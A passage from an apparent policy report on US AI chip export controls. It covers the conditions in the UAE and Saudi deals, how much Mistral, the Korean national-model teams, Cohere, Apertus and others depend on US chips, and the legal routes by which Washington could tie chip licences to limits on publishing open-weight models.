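Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so Humain still depends on licences. AMD's MI355X chips were running there by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to deploy about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with the large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts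 are for an unnamed American customer. If the chips are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, about 11,000 remain for other customers.

### The conditions by kind

| Kind of condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the United States | Matching investment for the campus, within a wider commitment of $1.4 trillion | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
| Chinese equipment and ties | G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and sold its Chinese investments | A general undertaking to protect US technology from foreign influence |
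| Security and customer checks | US security standards, joint work on customer checks, reporting to BIS | Security and reporting requirements for Humain, not published |
| Operation by US firms | American companies operate the campus, and they and approved providers have its computing power | No general requirement published |
| Company nationality | G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again | None published |
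| Models | "Responsible AI" standards in the Microsoft agreement | None published |

G42 has gone furthest in implementing the security conditions. It has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment for American chips, and it is testing a "common operating picture" that would let its US partners see in real time how the chips are being used. The UAE Embassy describes a system that tracks every workload cryptographically and checks that only authorised customers have access. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called it voluntary. However, G42 had a good reason to agree to it, because the State Department was offering continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

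American officials could probably use a system like this to detect that somebody was training a very large model on G42's chips, but it could not reveal whether the developer intended to publish the weights, because it was designed to catch forbidden customers.

The National reported that UAE officials at the March 2026 meeting wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE’s sovereign decision-making". The officials did not say which decisions they meant, but rules on what Emirati institutes may publish are an obvious candidate.

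### What remains secret

Most of these agreements are public only in summary. The full contract between Microsoft and G42 is private, as are the detailed commitments behind the May 2025 partnership and the conditions on the November 2025 authorisations. Officials have described the Saudi AI memorandum but have not released an operative text. US law generally keeps the contents of export licences confidential, so BIS would not normally publish even a harmless condition.

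One of these documents could therefore contain a promise about model weights. For example, G42 might have agreed to consult Washington before releasing a model above a certain size. But such a promise would be odd given the administration's support for open models at home, and it would have had no visible effect so far.

### What Gulf developers published meanwhile

Abu Dhabi has two main developers of open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes the Falcon series. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 series, partly with G42. The K2 series is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In Saudi Arabia, the government's data and AI authority developed the Arabic model ALLaM, which Humain has since taken over.

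| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | TII's own, with limits on selling access | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon 3 | TII | December 2024 | Up to 10 billion | TII's own | TII's own models |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi data and AI authority, now Humain | Early 2025 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | Trained from scratch |
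| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | Up to 34 billion | TII's own | Trained from scratch |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | January 2026 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. TII's licences are similar but add an acceptable-use policy.

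Emirati developers used American hardware. TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon, and used H100s for Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1. MBZUAI and G42 served K2 Think on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company in which G42 had invested. Jais, an earlier Arabic model from the same group of organisations, was trained in California on a Cerebras supercomputer. Export licences for the Gulf would not have covered such rented machines, because the chips never went to the Gulf.

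None of these models was large by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. MBZUAI trained the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 on about 12 trillion word fragments:

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

This is a twentieth of the rule's threshold. The chips that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025 could do the same computing in less than two days at 40 percent of peak speed. So Gulf developers have so far published models that needed much less computing power than they can now get, and it is unknown how Washington would view a far more capable Gulf model.

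In September 2025, after spending almost two years removing Chinese technology from its business, G42 helped to release K2 Think, a model that its partners had built on Chinese weights. No US agency is known to have objected in public, and ten weeks later the Commerce Department authorised G42's 35,000 chips. American officials evidently cared much more about Huawei's equipment, which might give China access to American technology, than about model weights that Alibaba had already released publicly. MBZUAI did build the second version of K2 Think on its own model, but it presented that as a matter of Emirati sovereignty.

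Humain has not released the weights of its larger ALLaM model, the 34-billion-parameter version behind the chat application it launched in August 2025. A company selling an application has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold weights, so this is weak evidence of American pressure.

The July 2026 rule could matter more to the open-weight developers than any of the earlier agreements. BIS approved G42 by name but not TII or MBZUAI. TII might count as a government agency, but MBZUAI, a university that relies on government grants, probably does not. Either could ask BIS for approval or rent computing power from an approved company.

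### The same bargain for other countries

The Trump administration has tried to open the Gulf arrangements to other countries. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of US companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. Successful groups can get diplomatic support and help from federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank. The packages must still comply with export controls, so one for Riyadh would need licences like any other shipment.

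The order requires each package to include AI models but does not require those models to be closed, so an American company could presumably offer an open-weight one. The programme might still weaken local developers through competition, since a government that buys an American model along with its chips has less need for one from its own university. Those developers would still be free to publish.

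Pax Silica is a group of governments that the State Department launched in December 2025. Members sign a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. According to its embassy, the UAE signed on 14 January 2026, joining Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands. At a summit of the group, the UAE promised support through investments and shared projects, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

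Pax Silica membership does not guarantee chips. Most members could already buy them without a licence, and Singapore lost that freedom in November 2026 despite being a member. As in the Gulf deals, the United States seeks cooperation on supply chains and distance from China, but it has much less to offer in return. The Pax Silica declaration includes no request to restrict open weights either.

### Whether Washington gave away its leverage

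Critics object first to what the United States accepted in exchange for chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS used the July rule to promise favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had paid for its $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. If private interests influenced who got chips, a buyer might conclude it could satisfy Washington without accepting restrictions on its technology.

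CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that "pay-to-export" arrangements weaken American leverage and make transfers of advanced technology seem normal, with little oversight. Its example was a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Gulf deals differ because the buyers accepted security conditions as well as spending money. But the criticism fits the July rule, which gave Emirati government agencies licence-free access to chips with no expiry date and no new published commitment in exchange.

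In November 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for export controls in the annual defence bill. Hancock links the renewed effort to the turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told her that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but look more closely at how customers use the chips.

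Defenders reply that the United States used its leverage to gain something worthwhile. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that writing American security standards into the deals encourages emerging markets to choose US technology over China's. Ambassador Al Otaiba has said the UAE is "not hedging" between suppliers. A country that builds its data centres, training software and security systems around American chips would find it expensive to switch later, so its dependence may grow as deliveries continue.

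The defenders' argument is stronger on China. G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the clearest example of chip access changing a foreign company's behaviour, and American firms will operate most of the capacity on the campus. The critics are right that the July rule gave up some control for little visible return. But Washington still has opportunities to ask for more, because G42's approval expires in April 2027, Humain needs a licence for each new stage of its plans, and both will want newer chips than they have. In three years of bargaining, Washington has used such opportunities to change whose equipment Gulf companies buy, who runs their data centres and even what nationality the companies hold, while they have continued to publish models.

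## How far developers in Europe, Asia and Canada depend on US chips

Unlike Gulf developers, those in France, South Korea, Canada, Japan and Switzerland can buy advanced US chips without a licence, so to use chip exports as leverage, Washington would have to threaten to stop sales it now allows. The harm from a cutoff would depend on how much of their work these developers could continue with the chips they already have and any substitutes they could find.

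### Measuring dependence

Nearly every large AI developer outside China trains on American chips, so in one sense they all depend on them completely. But a lab with a full data centre can keep working for a long time after its last delivery. A more useful measure is the share of its planned computing that a developer would lose over a given period if US supply stopped at the beginning:

dependence = 1 − (computing still available ÷ computing planned).

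Suppose a lab plans 10^26 operations next year and could do 6 × 10^25 of them on chips it would keep. Its dependence for that year is 40 percent. Its dependence might be zero for the next three months and 80 percent for the year after next, so a dependence figure means little unless the period is given.

Chips that the developer already owns count as available. BIS can restrict their resale but cannot turn them off, though they do wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate.

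The supply of new chips determines how fast a developer can grow. It affects the model after next more than the next one, because a data centre takes a year or more to plan and fill.

Rented computing is the easiest kind to lose. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to close a foreign customer's account, the company would have to obey, and could do so the same day. A local cloud company is safer while its existing chips last, but it needs new deliveries too. In November 2026 the British company Nscale switched on its first servers with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of chips, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Nscale's customers can rent the newest chips only because Nvidia is allowed to sell them to Nscale.

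A cut-off would not take away developers' software, but they write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and tune their models to its chips. For example, Nvidia describes a version of the earlier Mistral Large 3 in a 4-bit number format that its Blackwell chips handle directly. The weights would still work on another company's chips after conversion, but engineers would have to repeat the tuning. In the formula, this reduces the effective computing power a substitute chip adds, especially in the first months.

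### Mistral

The Paris company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though it was behind the leading Chinese ones and placed tenth of 23 models on a general index. It does better at programming, scoring 41 percent on a test of coding in a terminal, against 40 percent for China's GLM-5.3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

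Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 and adds that training took roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of peak speed, 60 days of training comes to:

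3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

This estimate is probably too high. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so that much compute would have trained it on about 67 trillion word fragments. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists training sets for open models, and the largest, for Alibaba's Qwen3, is 36 trillion fragments. Training Large 4 on 36 trillion would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The true figure is likely between the two estimates, or a tenth to a fifth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

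Mistral's chip count is less certain. Nvidia says the company's first deployment runs on 18,000 GB200 "systems". CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* reports 13,800 of the newer GB300s for a 44-megawatt site near Paris. Mistral says its GB200s arrived in July 2025 and its GB300s in December, so the two counts may describe different batches. Large 4 used only about a fifth of the chips on Nvidia's count, or 28 percent on CRN's.

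Some of Mistral's other chips are used to serve customers. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from Mistral in Europe, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* reports that the contract was worth billions of dollars. Mistral might not be able to take those chips back for its own training at short notice, but a company that can rent chips to Microsoft is not short of them in the way a small start-up is.

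Mistral is much more exposed in its plans. It wants 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. If deliveries stopped with 44 megawatts installed, its dependence on new chips would be:

- 1 − 44 ÷ 200 = 78 percent once the 200 megawatts should have been running; and
- 1 − 44 ÷ 1,000 = 96 percent at the 2030 target.

These figures are approximate because Mistral also has smaller sites and newer chips do more work per megawatt. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* mentions a 10-megawatt centre at Les Ulis for running models and a site in Sweden planned for development through 2027.

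Mistral has also begun selling this future capacity. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes "European Compute Units", which give customers who make multi-year commitments access to infrastructure the company will build. It has since raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, partly to expand its computing capacity for training, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Nvidia is one of the investors. Losing access to US chips would therefore hurt Mistral first as a cloud company with contracts to fulfil, and only later as a developer of models.

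### The Korean programme

South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to build national foundation models and supplies the teams with chips. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that in August 2026 the ministry kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It dropped Motif Technologies, although Motif's model had the highest benchmark score at the time of any model from outside the United States and China.

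SK Telecom's two most recent models show what a new generation of chips is worth. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train for about 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200s. It assumes that each chip would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 39 percent of peak, and so arrives at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in all. For the next model, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 70 days on 512 B200s. A B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion operations a second, so at 40 percent:

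512 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.0 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

SK Telecom could therefore do slightly more training with half as many chips. Both models have 33 billion active parameters, but the total parameter count rose from 519 billion to 688 billion.

Developers that already have a good model can also save compute by reusing some of its weights in the next one. Upstage did this with Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers started the model by transferring selected weights from Solar Open 1.

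LG is moving to a much larger model and will therefore need more chips. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* that Im Woo-hyung, LG's co-head of AI research, called the larger model an unavoidable strategic choice because small ones could not close the gap with the global technology companies.

The ministry is raising its support from around 768 B200s to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026. The new figure is very probably for each team, though Lee's report could be read as 1,000 for all three together. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that a ministry official put the cost at about 40 billion won per team for a six-month lease. If each team gets 1,000 chips, that is about 9,100 won, or a little over $6, per chip per hour. If the teams share 1,000, the price is three times as high, which is hard to believe.

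A thousand B200s running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times what A.X K2 needed. This is a thin margin for a team that also has to run experiments, and the ministry has to renew the support at each stage. But South Korea has far more chips than the programme uses. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 to the government and Korean companies, while the three teams need about 3,000. Even if only a tenth of the planned chips had arrived before a cut-off, the government could keep the teams supplied by moving chips from other uses.

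### Canada, Japan and Switzerland

Cohere, in Toronto, sells models to businesses and publishes the weights of some of them. It released the weights of Command A in March 2025 under a licence that allows only non-commercial use. Cohere trained Command A on H100s with software based on JAX, a Google programming tool that also runs on Google's own chips. It could therefore change chip suppliers more easily than many labs, but Google's chips are also American. The Canadian government has committed up to C$240 million towards Cohere's computing, in an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company subject to US law.

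Japan's Preferred Networks published the weights of PLaMo-100B in 2024. It trained the model on about 2 trillion word fragments, using roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and the government supported the computing. The company also designs its own processors, called MN-Core, but its recent plans for them focus on running models rather than training them. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, specialises in combining and compressing existing models. Its TinySwallow, released in January 2025, has 1.5 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Work of this kind needs little training compute, so losing access to US chips would do little to hinder it.

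Apertus is a public project of the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its largest model, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion fragments:

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The team used up to 4,096 of the roughly 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer. All of Alps could do about five times as much training in 90 days as the team did in total, although scientists in other fields also use it.

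| Developer | Open-weight release | Training operations | Chips | Who provides them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 4, October 2026 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 3,800 Grace Blackwells | Mistral |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2, 2026 | About 2.8 × 10^24 | 512 B200s | Company and state programme |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0, 2026 | About 1.5 × 10^24 for the previous version | Nvidia | Company and state programme |
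| Upstage | Solar Open 2, July 2026 | About 1.4 × 10^24 for the previous version | Nvidia | State programme |
| Cohere | Command A, March 2025 | Undisclosed | H100s | Mostly cloud companies |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B, 2024 | About 1.2 × 10^24 | Nvidia | Rented with state support |
| Sakana AI | TinySwallow, January 2025 | Very small | Nvidia | Rented |
| Apertus | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Swiss public supercomputer |

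None of these models took close to 10^26 operations to train, so a limit aimed only at very large clusters would not affect them, and the January 2025 quotas would not have either.

### Huawei, Korean and European chips

AMD, Google and Cerebras sell or rent alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but they are American, so a US government cut-off could cover them too. The main non-American alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths as many as an H100 and about a third as many as a GB300. Developers can train large models on Ascends. In 2025 Huawei's researchers described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of them, at 30 percent of peak speed.

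Replacing 18,000 GB300s would take a great many. If the GB300s run at 40 percent of peak and the Ascends at 30 percent:

18,000 × 2,500 × 0.4 ÷ (800 × 0.3) = 75,000 chips.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Huawei has probably increased production since, but Chinese developers are short of chips themselves. Huawei says its Ascend 950, scheduled for 2026, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a fifth of a GB300's speed.

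Huawei's chips also carry a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using certain Ascend chips might be violating US export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A French lab that switched to Huawei's chips after losing access to Nvidia's could give BIS a reason to penalise it further. That risk would matter more to Mistral, which has American customers and investors, than to a company the US government had already cut off entirely.

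Korean companies make respectable chips for running models. FuriosaAI's RNGD performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a tenth as many as a GB300. Lee reports that the Korean ministry gave Upstage credit for working with FuriosaAI. Rebellions, another Korean firm, has announced a chip about as fast as an H100. Supply is small, though. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced cards in January 2026, equal in peak speed to about 400 GB300s. TSMC makes them, so the United States could try to extend its foreign direct product rules to them.

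European designers such as VSORA in France and Axelera in the Netherlands also concentrate on running models. Nobody has shown that any of these Korean or European chips can train a model the size of Large 4, but they could free up Nvidia chips that can. If a lab uses a third of its Nvidia chips to answer customers' requests, moving that work to other chips would give it 50% more Nvidia chips for training.

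### Further training of a Chinese model

The best substitute for American chips may be a Chinese open-weight model, which a developer can adapt to its own language, documents or tasks. Suppose a lab takes Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, and trains it on another trillion word fragments, a generous amount for an adaptation:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 operations.

This is a thirtieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 500 H100s could do it in about 11 days. It would probably take somewhat longer because a trillion-parameter model is hard to split across so few chips, but most of the developers covered here could do the work on chips they have or could rent locally.

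Some purposes require no further training. Since August 2026, Mistral has offered customers GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai, on its own European servers. If Mistral could not train a successor to Large 4, it could keep selling access to the best Chinese models for as long as its chips lasted.

Politics limits this option more than computing does. South Korea pays for its programme because it wants models built by Koreans, and in January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud after a dispute over its use of parts of a Qwen model. In its release announcement, Mistral advertises Large 4 as trained from scratch in Europe "with clear lineage from inception to release". A model adapted from Kimi would be worth less to customers who pay for that European origin. It would also leave the developer dependent on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work.

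Adapted Chinese models are a serious problem for a government that wants to limit open releases. A lab that cannot afford to train its own model can publish one of these instead, as G42 and its partners did with K2 Think, and it may well be more capable than the model the lab would have trained.

### A lab with 18,000 chips that can buy no more

Suppose a European lab owns 18,000 GB300s, about the number that Nvidia gives for Mistral, and the United States refuses to let it have any more. If it uses all of them for one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, then in 90 days it can perform:

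18,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

This is above the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold and at least seven times the computation that Large 4 probably took. If the lab keeps half its chips for customers and experiments, it can still perform 7 × 10^25 operations with the rest. With 18,000 older H200s, running at the speed SK Telecom assumed for A.X K1, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^25 in the same time. A cut-off would therefore not affect the lab's next model, and would probably have little effect on the one after that.

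The lab falls behind because its competitors keep buying chips. Epoch AI has found that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues for two years, the largest training runs will be 25 times as big as on the day of the refusal, while the lab's will be the same size or slightly smaller. At Meta's rate of faults, with no repairs, about 15,000 of the lab's 18,000 chips would still work. A lab whose largest run used a quarter as much compute as the leaders' on the day of the refusal would be using a hundredth as much two years later.

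The difference in ability would be smaller, because everyone's methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. The leaders therefore multiply their effective compute by 5 × 3 = 15 a year, and the lab multiplies its own by 3. The time that the leaders need to make the lab's yearly progress is:

ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 5 months.

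The lab thus falls about 7 months further behind for each year without new chips. If it started 6 months behind, it would be about 20 months behind after two years. The assumed growth rate of training runs has little effect on this result. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's total stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and if training runs grew only that fast, the lab would still fall a little over 6 months further behind each year.

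The lab might improve less than threefold a year, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips, and the leading American labs don't publish their best methods. But it might do better, because Chinese developers have stayed within four to eight months of the best closed models with far less compute, and the lab can read their papers and download their weights. After two years at threefold a year, its 90-day run would be equivalent to about nine of today's, so its models would be much more capable than any open-weight model it could publish now, even though they would be further behind the best.

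### Who would be hurt, and how soon

Developers that rent from American cloud companies could be in trouble within days if the order covered rented computing as well as chip deliveries. Cohere is the clearest case among the larger developers. An interrupted training run is of little use unless the developer can move its saved progress to other chips, and Cohere would have to find several thousand of them while everyone else was also looking. Preferred Networks would face the same problem on a smaller scale, but Japanese cloud companies have enough Nvidia chips for models the size of its own.

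If the order covered only new chips, almost no developers would notice in the first three months. The Korean teams would be affected when they next asked for larger allocations, perhaps after six months to a year, and their government could reduce the effect by moving chips from elsewhere. Mistral would miss its 200-megawatt target in 2027, and its models would start to fall behind those of better-supplied competitors at about that time. Apertus could carry on until the Alps supercomputer, which opened in 2024, needed replacing.

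None of this would stop the planned release of a model that a developer had already trained. Mistral showed Large 4 to the public on 6 October 2026 and posted the weights 23 days later, after improving the model with three more weeks of reinforcement learning on chips it owned. If the United States had halted all chip sales to France on 7 October, Mistral could still have finished that training and posted the weights on 29 October. It could also have posted the model without the extra training. Users need few chips as well, since a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s.

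If the US denied a lab new chips, the greatest effect would be on the models the lab hoped to train two or three years later. The denial might even give the lab a reason to release its existing model sooner, as the chip shortage may have done for Chinese labs.

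## Legal ways to attach a release limit to chip supply

No US rule or published agreement makes a chip delivery depend on whether the buyer publishes its models, but US law would probably allow such a condition. The US government could write a release limit into a single buyer's licence, treat training models for publication as a controlled use of chips, restrict exports of the weights themselves, or persuade an ally to pass its own law. The first three would rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR.

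### A condition in a licence or approval

The Act, in the U.S. Code section *Authority of the President*, allows the Secretary of Commerce to require licences "or other authorizations" for controlled items and to attach to either "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons". The Secretary can also demand information from the buyer and suspend or revoke the licence. Validated end user status is one of these other authorisations, so BIS can attach conditions to it too.

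BIS might license a shipment of Nvidia chips to Humain on condition that Humain ask BIS before publishing any model above a certain size. There are precedents for conditions on what a foreign buyer does after delivery. In its January 2026 policy on certain chips for China, printed in the Federal Register, BIS expects the buyer to screen its customers rigorously so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* forbids BIS from charging a fee to consider an application, but the licensing provisions do not similarly ban asking for a promise about publication.

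A lawyer for Humain could object that Congress treated items and activities differently. The president may control items subject to US jurisdiction no matter who handles them. Under the same section, he may control activities only when US persons carry them out and they relate to things like missiles, chemical weapons or foreign intelligence services. Publishing a model is an activity, and Humain is not a US person. BIS would answer that it was only setting the terms on which Humain could have an item, as it did for validated owners in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's answer seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

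A court might never rule on whether a release limit is legal. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observed that judges almost never review export decisions, and that about the only way to get a hearing is to claim a violation of a constitutional right. The 2018 Act kept most of the agency's protection from judicial review.

BIS can attach a condition only to a licence or approval that it grants. It therefore cannot attach one to chip exports to France, South Korea or the Emirati government agencies that it exempted in July 2026. If the Technology Innovation Institute counts as one of those agencies, BIS has no licence in which to restrict the institute's Falcon releases.

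### A control on training models for publication

The Act also requires the Secretary to list end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and to restrict shipments of controlled items for those uses. The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies regulates chips by end use. A similar control for open-weight models could require a licence when a supplier knows that someone will use the chips to train a model with, say, 10^25 operations or more and then publish its weights.

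Such a control could apply in every country, including those whose companies otherwise need no licence. If BIS copied the rest of the November rule, the control would also bind people who had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster explains that the data-centre control covers later transfers and changes of use by whoever holds the chips, and that it still applies to American chips after they are built into a foreign-made machine. A lab would therefore still be subject to the licence requirement if a French manufacturer built the chips into its own servers.

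The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act quickly because, as it noted in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Act exempts its regulations from the usual requirement to issue a proposal and take comments first. However, it would have to explain why publication is a threat. BIS was able to describe the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies already needed licences to own the same chips, but there is no existing control on publication to extend.

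Timing is a bigger difficulty. The data-centre control depends on what the parties know when the chips are transferred or their use changes. But a lab may decide to publish a model's weights only after training and testing it, when it no longer needs the chips for that model. Mistral advertises that it publishes weights, so its suppliers could hardly deny knowing. The control would be much harder to enforce against a lab that kept its plans private, so it would mainly affect developers who say publicly that they release weights.

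BIS could get around this by requiring a licence for all training above the threshold, then exempting owners who certify that they will ask before publishing. The certificate would be similar to the one that chip owners in the 18 close allies would have signed under the AI Diffusion Rule, with an added promise about publication. Chips that a lab already uses to train open models would still be a problem, because nobody would be transferring them or changing their use. According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's assertions about data centres that already served Chinese companies are contestable. Requiring open-weight developers to get licences for chips they already use would be at least as contestable.

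### A control on the weights

BIS could bring back ECCN 4E091, its former control on model weights, without the exclusion for published ones. Section 734.7(a) separately places published technology and software outside the EAR, so BIS would have to make an exception to that provision for weights, as it does for some encryption software, and state that posting them online is an export. It would also need to restore the foreign direct product rule under which it claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

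The result would have the widest reach of any US measure. It would cover a Paris lab's model even if the lab had bought its chips years earlier, when no conditions applied. BIS could also enforce it against American websites such as Hugging Face, which is based in New York and would have to refuse unlicensed files. The lab could still post the model elsewhere, for example on Alibaba's ModelScope, but doing so would break US law, though not necessarily French law.

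Another statute might protect publication. The Export Control Reform Act does not let BIS control anything that section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, exempts from the president's authority. That section protects "information or informational materials" such as publications, films and news feeds, in any format. It has an exception for material controlled under an older export law, but Congress has since repealed most of that law, so it is unclear how much the exception still covers. Nobody has established whether a file of model weights counts as informational material. If it does, the president cannot override the protection, because the U.S. Code preserves an override only for the part of section 203(b) on humanitarian donations.

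The Act also requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items make a US control ineffective, which is another reason to limit the control to models more capable than the best Chinese open-weight models.

### A law passed by the ally

The Act requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation in setting up controls consistent with American ones. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to do this by offering larger quotas in return for security assurances, and a company applying for a licence could name the foreign officials with whom the US government should discuss those assurances. Washington could make a similar offer to an ally that agrees to a release limit. For example, it could promise not to add that ally to the list of countries that need licences.

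An ally's law would apply to everyone under its jurisdiction, whatever chips they used and whoever owned the chips, so a lab could not escape the limit by switching to Huawei's. The ally's regulators and courts would enforce the limit, and they can search an office in Paris or Seoul far more easily than BIS can.

A release limit could build on existing legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk even if the weights are open. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places safety duties on developers of the largest models. Neither law requires developers to get government approval before publishing a model.

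One drawback is that the ally has to agree, and in a democracy its parliament usually has to agree as well. The American promise about chip supply would also be fragile, because unless Congress wrote it into law, it would no longer be binding after the next change of policy. BIS, for example, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule less than four months after publishing it.

### A sample condition and four hard cases

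A first draft of a licence condition might read:

> The buyer will not publish the weights of any model it trains on these chips using 10^25 or more operations, unless BIS agrees.

This threshold is a tenth of the old one. It would probably cover Mistral Large 4, but not Apertus 70B or the Korean models whose training totals are known. The draft becomes unclear when applied to ordinary industry practice.

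**Older chips.** Suppose a company in Riyadh has 8,000 H100s from an earlier licence with no release condition, then buys newer chips under the draft. It uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model on the old chips and another 4 × 10^24 to finish it on the new ones. The total is 1.3 × 10^25, but the chips that carry the condition performed less than a third of the operations, so the company can argue that the model is exempt.

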